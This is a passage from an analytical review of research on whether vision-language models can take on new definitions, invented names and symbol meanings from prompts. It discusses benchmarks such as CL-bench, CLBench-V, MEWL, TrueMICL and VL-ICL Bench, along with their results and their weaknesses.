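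The nine recovered tasks also may not all have been misreadings, because whoever writes the description does part of the work by deciding which details matter. The written teaching material was tidier than the original too, since Chen and colleagues consolidated it rather than transcribing it. And a model can see a picture correctly and still reason about it badly. In Xue and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did far worse on pictures of shapes than on their names, even with the rule stated. Some of that gap may come from misreading, but some may come from the difficulty of manipulating shapes that the model has not put into words. It would be useful to add a condition in which the model first writes its own description of the board, since a wrong answer after a correct description would rule out misreading as the cause.

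The 24 tasks also leave out most of what makes a manual difficult. Chen and colleagues could use only tasks that can be translated into text, so they excluded the long procedural ones, where much of the work is finding the right page. The estimate of "nine of 15" covers small, clean puzzles and one model.

### Looking in the wrong place

For the full benchmark, Chen and colleagues sorted the failed answers into four types of error. Context anchoring fails when the model doesn't find the right page, frame, region or example. Visual evidence extraction fails when the model looks at the right thing but misreads it, such as by taking a piece on one square to be on the next. Context reasoning errors are those where the model uses a wrong rule or misapplies the right one. Response construction errors are answers that are mostly right but omit an exception or don't match the requested form.

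A failed answer could receive up to three labels. The ranges below show how often each label appeared among the failures of the six models.

| Label | Rule systems | Procedures | Empirical discovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visual evidence extraction | 37–64% | 25–41% | 26–33% |
| Context anchoring | 0–6% | 14–32% | 0–13% |
| Context reasoning | 11–39% | 15–36% | 50–71% |
| Response construction | 17–44% | 32–50% | 0–7% |

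Misreading is common in all the task types, but the model looks in the wrong place mostly in manual and workflow tasks. This makes sense because a manual has many similar pages, while a board game task usually has one board. In empirical discovery, the model more often infers the wrong rule, such as one about direction when the examples vary in distance.

Chen and colleagues conclude that visual extraction and anchoring are the largest bottlenecks and that response construction accounts for a smaller share of failures. Their labels only partly support this, because in the procedural tasks response construction was the most frequent label, or tied for most frequent, for all six models. A benchmark that marks an answer wrong for one missing condition will produce many response construction failures, and a less strict one would probably produce fewer.

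The labels are also uncertain. An AI agent assigned them from the request, the answer, the criteria and the judge's verdict, without access to the pictures, and people then reviewed some of them. If a model puts a piece on C4 when the criteria require C5, it may have misread the board, or read it correctly and moved the piece wrongly, and the answer's text won't always show which.

One reported error involves a board game similar to shogi, or Japanese chess. The teaching material lets a player drop a second pawn into a column, but not a third. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected a legal drop because standard shogi forbids a second pawn. This is classified as a context reasoning error because the model applied the familiar rule instead of the one it was taught, not because it misread the material.

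Assembly manuals were the hardest kind of task in the benchmark, with an average pass rate of 4.2% across the six direct runs and the two agent runs. The model sees a photograph of a partly built object and has to work out which step comes next. This requires matching the photograph with a drawing that shows the object from another angle, several parts earlier or later in the assembly. In one example, GPT-5.4 thinking found the right general region of the manual and chose the right group of parts, but confused the step that was already complete with the one in progress.

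Chen and colleagues tested how much of this difficulty comes from finding the page. They gave three versions of a set of assembly tasks to GPT-5.4 thinking.

| Version | Tasks solved | Criteria met |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole manual | 0% | 59.0% |
| Whole manual, plus the number of the relevant page | 0% | 70.5% |
| Cropped view of the relevant content | 12.5% | 63.8% |

The page number helped the model meet more of the criteria but didn't lead to a single solved task, so finding the page was only part of the problem. The model solved tasks only with cropping, which improved the criteria score less than the page number did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the crop may remove the neighbouring steps, which the model needs to judge how far the build has got. The number of tasks isn't given, and 12.5% could be one success in eight, so the ordering of the last two rows is weak evidence for any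 particular way of presenting a manual.

The same paper reports that complicated rules were not necessarily hard when the board was clean and the evidence easy to find, and that simple rules could be hard when the page was dense. For the blue square, this would mean that the definition is safer in a plain legend with one icon than in a crowded one, however simple the rule.

### Can models make out the symbols at all?

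A model that finds the right page can still misread the symbols on it. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, tested models on more than 13,000 questions about handwritten Chinese characters, emoji, mathematical figures, physics diagrams and chemical structures. The study tests whether a model can tell one small mark from another, an ability that definitions depend on. It doesn't test definitions in context, because the symbols all keep their usual meanings.

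The models failed most clearly on fake characters, which look like Chinese characters but have an error, such as a missing stroke. The models had to find the fakes in handwritten text. Li and colleagues scored them with F1, which here runs from 0 to 100 and falls if a model misses fakes or flags real characters. Most models scored below 2. Instead of flagging a fake, they often transcribed it as the nearest real character, which Li and colleagues call forced normalization.

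A model can fail a test of definitions because it didn't see the symbol correctly. Suppose a prompt shows the standard circuit symbol for a resistor with one extra stroke, and defines it as a heater. A model that answers "resistor" appears to have fallen back on the familiar meaning, but it may not have seen the extra stroke, in which case it had no reason to apply the new definition. A researcher could check by asking the model how the modified symbol differs from the standard one before asking what either means.

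In the scientific material, models were often worse at recognising symbols than at answering questions that seem to require more thought. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.1% on identifying the elements in chemical structures and 26.7% on identifying the bonds, but 86.7% on predicting the products of reactions. GPT-4o scored 26.3% on a task about the elements of geometric figures and 77.7% on checking definitions of functions. Li and colleagues think that models make up for poor vision with prior knowledge and any text in the picture. One model, asked to count the zeros of a function, took the formula $y = \log_2(x)$ from the label, so it did not need to identify the curve. Models also seemed to recognise an ammeter and a voltmeter by the letters "A" and "V", and one interpreted the "P" marking a sliding contact as power.

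The recognition and reasoning questions come in different forms, which weakens these comparisons. An open model based on LLaMA 3 often replied that it couldn't analyse the image, yet it scored 66.7% on checking whether geometric definitions were consistent. If that task allows only two answers, the score isn't far above guessing. The human results make the pattern somewhat more convincing, because they show that the more complex questions weren't simply easier than the recognition ones. Five volunteers answered 1,000 of the questions, and they did best on recognition and worse as the tasks became more complex.

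Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is how models cut an image into patches, which might blur thin lines and exact connections. They did not test this directly, and some evidence supports a different explanation. In Shahgir and colleagues' experiments with squiggles, a model's internal vectors often contained enough information to pick the right match when its answer was wrong. But the squiggles were isolated shapes, and a model may well lose a bond in a crowded molecule at an earlier stage of processing.

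The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and their performance differed a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.2% on recognising electrical symbols, while most models averaged below 30% on recognition across the physics diagrams. Later models may do better. These scores are a reason to avoid defining two icons that differ by one thin line, though they don't show that a current model would miss a large blue square.

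### When the rules are plain text

Pictures can't fully explain these failures, because models also fail to follow rules given entirely as text. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with *CL-bench*, which has 1,899 tasks based on 500 pieces of teaching material. Experts created the material by inventing content, such as the laws of a fictional country or the syntax of a new programming language, by altering existing facts and definitions, or by drawing on obscure and very recent sources. Preparing each piece of material and its tasks took about 20 hours.

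Ten models, all in reasoning mode, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7% both overall and on the 566 tasks that involve a system of rules. The scoring is again all-or-nothing, and a task has 16.6 criteria on average, so a model that met each one independently 92% of the time would solve only about 25% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 could therefore have met most of the criteria despite its low score.

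Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something in the material and 61.5% used something from it incorrectly, so at least 16.8% did both. As shares of all its answers, including the correct ones, these figures are about 42% and 47%. For DeepSeek V3.2, the weakest of the ten models, they are about 57% and 52%. GPT-5.1 therefore overlooked material much less often than DeepSeek V3.2, but misused it only slightly less often.

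An example with a drone delivery service shows both errors. Gemini 3 Pro had the documentation for the service's software, and the user asked it to use a nonexistent function for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods. It correctly refused to use the function, so it had consulted the documentation. But its alternative left out a mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't specify which drone to send or where. The response met two of the four criteria.

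The way the rules are written also seems to matter. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involve regulations, which can be consulted like a reference manual, but most solved fewer than 15% of those based on invented mathematics. Most models solved 25% to 35% of the tasks when the material was shorter than about 4,000 tokens, and only 5% to 10% when it was longer than 32,000. Length is probably not the only reason for this drop, since longer material may also contain harder rules.

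A more recent model doesn't necessarily score higher. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of the tasks, 5.6 points fewer than GPT-5.1, and Dou and colleagues found that it often lost the thread in long material and violated constraints stated there. On *CL-bench*, the tracking site LLM Stats puts the later MiniMax M3 at 20.5%. There is also a result for GPT-5.5 on *CL-bench Life*, the companion test built from everyday material such as group chats and personal notes. It solved 22.2% of those tasks, the best of twelve models, which averaged 14.5%, according to besthub.dev's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*

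That article takes the lower scores as a sign that everyday material is harder. This may be true, but GPT-5.1 grades *CL-bench* with low reasoning effort and the companion with high effort, and higher effort might lead it to find more faults. Stronger models have since come out, so the scores are best taken as a record of failures in early and mid-2026 rather than a limit on current models.

### How much of CLBench-V tests new rules

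*CL-bench* has no pictures. To fill that gap, Wei, Li and colleagues (July 2026) built *CLBench-V*, which combines 14 sets of tasks into one test of 3,443 items. Nearly all the items need pictures or documents converted from pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best of six models, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, scored 0.2847, and the other five scored between 0.185 and 0.2.

These scores are low, but very little of the benchmark requires a model to follow a new definition. In one part, the model has to find routes on a transit map. In another, it has to calculate a company's return on equity, using a standard formula and figures from the company's report. Such tasks test whether a model can find and read information. Only 677 items belong to the level that Wei and colleagues call new knowledge learning, and in 581 of those the model must predict a medical paper's findings from the text that comes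 before its results. A good prediction may draw on general medical knowledge, and it doesn't require the model to accept a made-up rule.

That leaves 96 items, or 2.8% of the benchmark, with rules that hold only in the prompt. They come from *CL-bench*, with the tables turned into images. Four of the six models solved none of them. GPT-5.4 scored 0.0104 and Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.0938, equivalent to one and nine tasks. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B is one of the four models that solved none, yet it has the highest score for new knowledge learning, 0.3536, all of which comes from the medical papers.

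Technical problems may also affect the overall ranking. Nearly a third of the benchmark, 1,063 items, consists of multiple-choice questions about scientific figures. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B got 48% of these right and the other models between 9% and 16%. Random guessing would score above 16% if the questions have six options or fewer. The other models do reasonably well elsewhere, so perhaps they gave answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't extract. In another part of the benchmark, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B scored zero on the financial reports because they exceeded its maximum input length.

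Wei and colleagues found almost no correlation between input length and score for Qwen3.6-27B on *CLBench-V* (−0.004, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation). This seems to conflict with the sharp drop in scores on longer inputs in *CL-bench*, but the two analyses are hard to compare because *CLBench-V* mixes very different tasks. If some of the long tasks are easy, they can hide a decline within each type of task.

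The 96 table tasks come closest to directly testing whether models find it harder to learn a rule from an image than from text. The comparison can't be made yet because Wei and colleagues report no scores for the same tasks with the tables left as text. The 17.2% average on *CL-bench* is a poor substitute because it covers all of that benchmark's tasks and comes from other models and a different judge. The difference in judges is a particular concern because Qwen3.6-27B judged the image versions and also had by far the best result, and judge models tend to favour their own output. A proper comparison would give each model both versions of the 96 tasks and use a judge that isn't one of the models being tested.

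## Giving an object a new name

The shortest definition a prompt can give is a name, as when a picture has the caption "This is a dax". The model only has to attach the word to the object in the picture and recognise or use the word when the object appears again. Naming is a good case for studying attachment because there is no rule to carry out and most of the other stages are easy.

### Two invented words in 2021

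Tsimpoukelli and colleagues ran an early test of this with a system they named Frozen. They took a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained only on text, and kept its weights fixed while they trained a vision encoder on about three million captioned pictures. The encoder learned to turn each picture into just two vectors, each the same length as a word vector, that led the language model to write the right caption. Each training example contained only one picture and one caption, so any ability to learn a name from a prompt with several pictures presumably came from what the language model had learned from text.

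The test used photographs from miniImageNet, a standard collection for learning categories from a few examples. The prompt showed pictures of two categories, labelled "dax" and "blicket", and then a new picture from one of them. Frozen had to write the correct word and stop. A second version used the categories' real names, and each version also had a form with five categories instead of two.

| Pictures per category | Two invented names | Two real names | Five invented names | Five real names |
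|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 57.9% | 66% | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 58.9% | 66% | 21.3% | 33.8% |
| Guessing among the names | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

With two invented names, Frozen scored about nine percentage points above chance. With five, it scored no better than chance, although it reached about 34% on the same categories under their real names. So Frozen could tell some of the five categories apart, and much of the difficulty was in attaching new names to them.

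The gap between the columns reflects both the difficulty of using a new word and Frozen's earlier exposure to the real names. Many of those names appeared in its caption training, so it could sometimes name the last picture without learning anything from the examples. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues acknowledge both effects. They also report that varied pictures of a category helped more than repeats of one picture, but the final scores hardly differ, at 58.9% with five different pictures and 58.5% with one picture repeated five times.

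A further test measured whether Frozen could answer questions containing the new words. After seeing a few pictures of a dax and a blicket, Frozen was asked a question that used one of the words, about a new photograph showing both objects. It answered 1.6% of these questions correctly with no examples and 7.9% with five pictures per word. When the questions used real names, it reached 10.5%. The scores are low partly because only one exact answer counted, but a version of the system trained without seeing the pictures stayed at 0.4% on the invented words, so the pictures contributed something.

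### When it isn't clear what the word refers to

In *MEWL* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the learner has to work out what invented words refer to, whereas a caption under a single object leaves little doubt about what it names. The benchmark has nine kinds of puzzle. Each puzzle shows six pictures of simple solids, all labelled with invented words, and then a seventh picture with five possible answers, so guessing scores 20%.

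In one kind of puzzle, every picture shows three objects and comes with three words, with no indication of which word goes with which object. If "dax" appears with the first and fourth pictures, and the only object in both is a small red cube, then "dax" must mean that cube. In another kind of puzzle, a hand points at one of the objects. The learner has to assume that the speaker chose a word that singles that object out, so a word for the only cube among cylinders probably means "cube".

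The 217 people whose answers counted averaged 73.7%. The best model that saw the pictures, a small open version of DeepMind's Flamingo, averaged 41.0%. It came fairly close to people on words for numbers (84.2% against 93.9%), but did no better than guessing on the three-object puzzles (19.2% against 79.1%) and the pointing puzzles (18.0% against 54.8%).

This happened even though Jiang and colleagues had trained the model on the benchmark's own training puzzles, while the people had only a short tutorial. The words change from puzzle to puzzle, so the training could teach the model how such puzzles work, but not what any word meant.

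GPT-3.5 had no such training and received written descriptions instead of the pictures. It solved 98.2% of the three-object puzzles. The descriptions included only the relevant features, which, as Jiang and colleagues say, makes the puzzle close to translation, because the model has to find the English phrase that always appears with "dax". This is the same shortcut as replacing "lion" with "dog". The models are old and a current one would very likely do better, but the result shows that a 2023 model could do the reasoning needed to pair words with objects once someone else had described the scene.

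### Ninety objects and their altered versions

Both of these tests gave new words to things that English can already describe. In June 2026 Tür and colleagues released the Novel Visual References Dataset, which gives invented names to 90 objects of varying familiarity. Thirty are known things, such as a moose or a corkscrew. Thirty are combinations of known things, such as a lion covered in bird feathers or a drone crossed with a dagger. The last thirty are entirely new, built from specifications like a squat pyramid whose faces bow inward.

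Each object also comes in altered versions, with 11 types of alteration and up to 20 steps of each, which brings the total to 19,176 images. Noise, shrinking, pixelation, compression and colour shifts leave the object's structure unchanged. For the other six types, an image generator changes the texture, background, drawing style or shape, or adds or removes parts. Each step usually builds on the previous one, so a dolphin that has lost a fin then loses another part. Tür and colleagues checked 100 of the generator's edits by hand and found 18 faulty.

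The researchers tested three open models (Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics-3 8B and Molmo-2 8B) and two closed ones (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), using three measures.

The first is naming. The prompt shows the original object captioned with its invented name, along with four similar-looking photographs with ordinary one-word captions. It ends with an altered version of the object, the words "This image is best described by the reference:" and a blank for the model to fill.

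The second is the averaged log-probability described earlier, computed on the same pictures. For a name with the tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_N$ and a prompt $C$, the score is

$$\frac{\log P(t_1 \mid C) + \log P(t_2 \mid C, t_1) + \cdots + \log P(t_N \mid C, t_1, \ldots, t_{N-1})}{N}$$

The score is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the name.

For the third measure, the model sees only two pictures. The first comes with the sentence "Let's call the object in this image" and the invented name, and the second is an altered version. The model rates the statement that both could have that name from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Thirty people answered the same question, with three rating each of 800 pairs, for a total of 2,400 human judgments.

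### Known objects keep their old names

All five models used the invented name least for known objects and most for fully novel ones, with composed objects in between. GPT-4o mini favoured ordinary names especially strongly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used the new ones most often. The log-probabilities of the three open models largely show the same pattern. For known objects, the invented name scored low at every step of alteration, so "blomwich" was not a likely alternative when these models wrote "chair".

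Part of this pattern comes from the objects being compared. A chair has one ordinary name that competes with the new one, a lion with feathers has two possible ones, and a fully novel object has none. A model that has no word for an object is likely to copy an unusual word from the prompt, so frequent use of the new name for novel objects may reflect the lack of an alternative as much as learning. Frozen's test was stricter in this respect because it used two invented words, and copying the wrong one counted as an error.

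### How far a new name stretches

The ratings show which objects a model applies the name to. Human and model ratings largely followed the same pattern. Both fell most when an object gained or lost parts or had its shape deformed, and much less when only its colour changed. Across all conditions, the rank correlation between human and model ratings ranged from 0.74 for Idefics-3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini.

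Most models kept applying the new name to objects after people had stopped. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

People also rated novel objects about two points lower than known ones at the last step, while the models rated all the categories much alike. Tür and colleagues connect this with the theory that people think of familiar kinds as having an identity beneath their appearance. On this theory, people still consider a moose without antlers a moose, but they can judge a novel object only by its looks. The images themselves may also explain part of the gap. Known objects were the hardest for the image generator to alter, so the altered moose may have changed less than the altered pyramid. That can't account for the models' flat ratings, though,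 since they were given the same pictures.

Over-extension could also come from a general tendency to agree. To test this, Tür and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of pictures in which the two objects were entirely different. Its most common rating was 3, but in 30% of cases it answered 6, agreeing that both objects could have the same name. In most of those cases, the second picture showed a fully novel object.

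The word "could" in the question may invite this agreement, since any two things could share a name if somebody decided so. But the 30 human participants read the same wording, and each answered "disagree" or "strongly disagree" to all five unrelated pairs they saw as attention checks. So at least some of Qwen2-VL's agreement with new names probably reflects a general tendency to say yes. The check covered only this model, so the other four models' ratings may or may not have the same problem.

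Which objects a model applies a new name to also depends on how the prompt introduces the name. In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) gave nonsense names to toy solids without specifying whether the names referred to shape or colour. If a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", a yellow cube could be either. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini favoured shape overall, as people do. In the naming tasks, this preference was stronger when the examples were pictures than when they were sentences.

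When the object was described in a sentence, the models leaned more towards colour if colour came first ("An object that has color red and shape cube") than if shape did. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models treat whatever comes first as more relevant. This is often a sensible way to read human writing, but a picture has no such order to go by.

Over-extension wasn't universal here. When the examples were sentences and the prompt named only one category, Claude and GPT-4o mini did not extend the name to anything that matched only in shape or only in colour. Since a model may or may not extend a blue square's name to a red square, the prompt should say that the colour matters if a red square must not trigger the rule.

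### Accepting a name and using it

In the rating task, the model judges whether a name is acceptable, while in the naming task it has to produce the name itself. A model that can do the first can't always do the second. GPT-4o mini's ratings matched human ratings more closely than any other model's, but it strongly favored ordinary names when it had to write them. Its results on the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.29, compared with 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and between 0.35 and 0.45 for the three open models.

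Tür and colleagues expect this asymmetry to make models poor conversation partners. A user who has agreed on a name with a model will be confused if the model understands the name but never uses it. Some of the asymmetry may come from the prompts, however. The naming task introduced the name in a caption among four ordinary captions, without a sentence like "Let's call the object" to propose an agreement. It also required models to distinguish more pictures. Rerunning the task with the "Let's call" sentence would show how much of the asymmetry remains when the prompt explicitly proposes the name.

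Waiting for the model to use the new name can miss a meaning it has learned, and asking whether the name fits an object can reward a model that always says yes. Showing several objects and asking which one is the blomwich avoids both problems, because the model doesn't have to write the name and can't answer correctly by saying yes.

### Is it a fault to keep saying "chair"?

Children tend to assume that each thing has only one name, a tendency psychologists call mutual exclusivity. A child who sees a rubber duck and an unfamiliar toy, and hears "Look at the blicket", will usually assume the unfamiliar toy is the blicket. Tür and colleagues say that the models' reluctance to rename known objects is similar to this tendency.

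The naming task seems only loosely similar to the situation in which children use mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each object has only one name. The assumption helps a child work out which object a new word refers to when nobody has told them. In the naming task, the caption already identifies the object, so the assumption isn't needed.

There is also evidence that models are poor at the inference when it is needed. Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, placed one invented object among familiar toys in a furnished room and asked models questions such as "Where is the dax?" They counted only cases where the model had correctly found the familiar objects. If $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model then points to the invented object and $p_{\text{known}}$ the probability that it points to a familiar one, the score is

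$$\frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{known}}}{p_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{known}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the model always picks the invented object when it picks any object at all. With one familiar toy in the room, CogVLM scored highest of the six models, at 0.47, and three models scored slightly below zero. With two familiar toys, CogVLM fell to 0.05 and the other five scored between −0.29 and −0.68.

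Thai and colleagues attribute the fall to the harder scene. But a model that picks objects at random scores 0 with one familiar toy and $(1/3 - 2/3) = -0.33$ with two, so guessing alone would produce much of the fall. Under either explanation, most of these models had little or no mutual exclusivity. Tür and colleagues tested different models, so the comparison is tentative, but it suggests that renaming a chair is difficult because models associate it strongly with its old name, not because they follow a principle that things have only one name.

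Whether a model is wrong to write "chair" instead of the new name depends on the prompt. If the prompt states that the new name replaces the old one, "chair" is an error. But the naming task asked what the image is "best described by", and most people would say "chair" for a picture of a chair. They might take the one caption that used "blomwich" for a brand name or a mistake. The human participants only gave ratings, so it is not known how often people would have written "blomwich". The study therefore shows that models tend to keep the usual names of known objects, but not that they do so more than people.

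### Names that form in conversation

Many new names are never explicitly defined. Two people who repeatedly have to pick out the same odd shape might first call it "the one that looks like a skater with a leg out behind" and later just "skater". Psychologists study this with repeated reference games, in which one player, the director, describes a target and the other has to find it among several pictures. The same targets recur over several rounds. Many of these games use tangrams, which are silhouettes made from seven geometric pieces. By the last rounds, the short name gets its definition from the earlier conversation.

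Tangrams are hard for models to identify from a first description. *TRACE* (Bingham, 2026) tested six models that score how well a picture fits a text. The models chose the right shape out of twelve 15% to 39% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for people and about 8% for guessing.

Models are much more accurate when they have a record of the conversation. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) gave four open models transcripts of games between people, with the right answer after each earlier description. Without a transcript, the models were only slightly above chance. With the earlier rounds of the same game, their accuracy rose to about 80%. With rounds from other games it reached only 30% to 50%, so general practice at the task doesn't explain the improvement. Accuracy was also low when the transcript left out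 the earlier descriptions of the target shape. The models had evidently picked up names that belonged to one conversation. They may not have needed the pictures, though, because once a transcript pairs "skater" with the letter F, a model can answer by matching the words.

Models are worse at creating such names than at following them. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hua and Artzi in which models could often interpret a partner's shortened descriptions but were less able to shorten their own. Stronger models haven't clearly fixed this. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies with 42 human pairs in a tangram game. GPT-5 found the target in 95% of rounds, but its descriptions stayed at about 90% of their original number of content words. People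 cut theirs to about half by mid-game and to about 30% near the end. They arrived at names like "the batman", while GPT-5 wrote descriptions like "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle".

The two copies of GPT-5 used many of the same words, but this seems to be because one model was describing the same shape twice, with no agreement between the players. Wang and colleagues tested this by creating artificial pairs, matching descriptions of the same shape from players who had never talked to each other. GPT-5's overlap was 98% in both real and artificial pairs. For people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones.

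The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5. The instructions did not reward short messages, and a session ended as soon as a player gave away the target's label. A given piece came up only 1.7 times in an average GPT-5 session, against 3.9 times for people, so GPT-5 had little chance to settle on a name. However, people were already shortening their messages the second time they mentioned a piece.

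A model can shorten its descriptions without helping its partner identify the object. Zeng and colleagues had people and GPT-5.2 identify twelve baskets over four rounds, with GPT-5.2's reasoning turned off and a prompt asking it to be concise. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, its descriptions shrank about as fast as those between two people, but the person's accuracy fell by about 15 points a round, while human pairs gained 4. GPT-5.2 also reused a smaller share of its earlier words each time. It seems to have dropped words without keeping to a name its partner knew.

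However, Zeng and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Jones and colleagues in which pairs of models became more accurate and more consistent in their wording over 50 rounds. Pairs made up of a person and a model did poorly.

Models can be trained to shorten their descriptions over repeated use. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, had copies of Gemma 3 12B play simulated games and trained the describing model to prefer the shortest description that still worked. The training used no conversations between people. In later games with human listeners, the model's messages about photographs became 41% shorter over the course of the game, and success rose by 16%. For tangrams, the figures were 29% and 27%. Rewarding success alone made the messages 7% longer, and rewarding brevity alone made them short but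 harder to understand. Gemma could evidently keep to a short name once training rewarded it, so other models' long descriptions may also reflect what their training rewarded more than an inability to keep to a name.

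## Working out a symbol's meaning from examples

A prompt can use a symbol in several examples without defining it. The model then has to infer the meaning from the examples, and more than one meaning may fit. Arithmetic puzzles are convenient for studying this because it is easy to list the possible meanings and check which ones each example rules out.

### One missing operator

Suppose a prompt contains an image of "2 ? 3" with the answer 6 and an image of "4 ? 2" with the answer 8. A third image shows "3 ? 5" and has no answer. The question mark stands for the same operation in all three images, and the model has to supply the third answer.

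| Possible meaning of "?" | 2 ? 3 = 6 | 4 ? 2 = 8 | Answer to 3 ? 5 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Add | 5, ruled out | 6, ruled out | 8 |
| Subtract | −1, ruled out | 2, ruled out | −2 |
| Multiply | 6, fits | 8, fits | 15 |
| Add, then add one more | 6, fits | 7, ruled out | 9 |
| Triple the first number | 6, fits | 12, ruled out | 9 |
| Double the larger number | 6, fits | 8, fits | 10 |

If the only options are adding, subtracting and multiplying, the first example is enough to show that the symbol means multiplication. If the model also considers stranger rules, the second example rules out two that fit the first. But "double the larger number" fits both examples, because the smaller number is 2 each time, so an answer of 10 would still be consistent with the prompt. One more example, such as "3 ? 4" with the answer 12, would exclude this rule.

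Nearly everyone would answer 15 anyway, because multiplication is a common operation and doubling the larger number isn't. So prior knowledge helps here even though the question mark is a neutral symbol. A right answer therefore shows only a modest kind of task learning, in which the model picks out an operation it already knew.

### Early results on operators and names

*VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2025) calls this puzzle operator induction. Its version uses single digits and only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so one example is nearly always enough to identify the operation. The exceptions are 2 and 2, whose sum and product are both 4, and pairs whose second digit is 0, where adding and subtracting give the same result. If the three operations are equally common, a model that reads the digits correctly but picks an operation at random should be right about a third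 of the time.

The benchmark also includes the two-name test that Tsimpoukelli and colleagues used on Frozen, which uses invented words for categories of photographs. Zong and colleagues ran both tasks on 16 models, seven of which are shown in the table. "Best" is a model's highest accuracy at any number of examples, which slightly overstates performance because the highest score can come from a lucky run.

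| Model | Operators, no examples | Operators, best | Invented names, best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4V | 24.0% | 92.0% | 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 33.3% | 75.6% | 98.7% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 0.0% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
| IDEFICS2-8B | 36.7% | 47.2% | 61.5% |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5 | 36.7% | 41.7% | 91.0% |
| VILA-7B | 28.3% | 28.3% | 38.2% |
| Mantis-Idefics2 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 84.3% |

GPT-4V and LLaVA-OneVision clearly inferred operations from the examples. Six of the 16 models, including VILA and Mantis, never did better on operators with examples than without them.

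Learning an invented name for a kind of picture seems to be a different ability from working out what a symbol does. InternLM-XComposer2.5 learned invented names well but gained only five points from operator examples, while GPT-4V was the best model on operators but only fourth on names.

The name scores also look better than they are, because Zong and colleagues put the chance rate at effectively zero on the grounds that the model can write anything. A model that has learned only that the answer is always one of two words will score 50% by picking either, and Phi-3-Vision may have learned no more than that.

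To test how much the images contributed to the errors, Zong and colleagues replaced them with text for three of the models. Accuracy rose faster and more steadily as they added examples. They attribute this to text being easier for the models to read and making the prompts shorter. But prompt length explains little of the difficulty with operators. When they extended VILA's usable prompt from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000, its score on names rose from 38.2% to 54.0%, but its operator score stayed at 28.3%.

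These results are now mostly of historical interest. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 74.8% on operator induction for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, about the same as the best score from the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision. The smaller model scored 67.8% with two examples and 80.6% with five. One example is almost always enough in principle to identify the operator, so the extra ones probably help in some other way, perhaps by giving the model more chances to read the digits correctly.

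Many of the older models got worse with more examples. Wang and colleagues, who edited the stop sign into a diamond, found the opposite in the Qwen3-VL family. In one version of their tasks, they replaced object names with placeholders such as "target object", so that the examples had to show what the task was. Accuracy rose with more examples, and the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples.

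### Do models use the pictures in their examples?

A model might get an operator puzzle wrong because it ignored the images in the examples. Several papers claim that multimodal models in general have this problem. To test the claim, Chen and colleagues built TrueMICL in 2025, a set of tasks in which the examples' text alone shouldn't be enough to work out the rule.

TrueMICL has 860 items, of which 210 serve as examples and 650 as test questions. One of its seven tasks is operator induction. In another, the hands of a clock point to two numbers and the answer combines them, for instance by multiplying. An outlier task shows coloured shapes, and the examples show which feature of the odd one out to name. In a counting task, the examples show that the answer is the number of objects with a given colour or shape. Two other tasks are to complete sudoku grids and to complete palindromic numbers.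 The last task gives made-up names to film characters whose pictures appeared after the models' training.

The researchers compared three conditions: no examples, only the text of four examples, and four examples with their images. In the text-only condition, an operator example consists of the question "What is the result of the following mathematical expression?" and an answer, such as 12, without the expression itself. The model can tell that the answer should be a number, but not how to calculate it.

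Each cell below gives the accuracy in those three conditions, in that order.

| Task | Qwen2-VL | Idefics3 | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 13.7 / 18.7 / 67.3% | 6.7 / 10.3 / 16.0% | 9.3 / 11.3 / 14.3% |
| Clocks | 24.0 / 27.7 / 31.0% | 0.7 / 2.0 / 9.3% | 3.7 / 6.3 / 17.3% |
| Outliers | 41.3 / 46.3 / 86.7% | 50.0 / 52.7 / 59.7% | 39.0 / 45.3 / 61.7% |
| Counting | 34.3 / 41.7 / 86.0% | 19.0 / 23.0 / 25.0% | 8.3 / 13.0 / 24.3% |
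| Sudoku | 88.0 / 90.0 / 93.3% | 53.3 / 59.3 / 86.7% | 46.7 / 52.7 / 84.7% |
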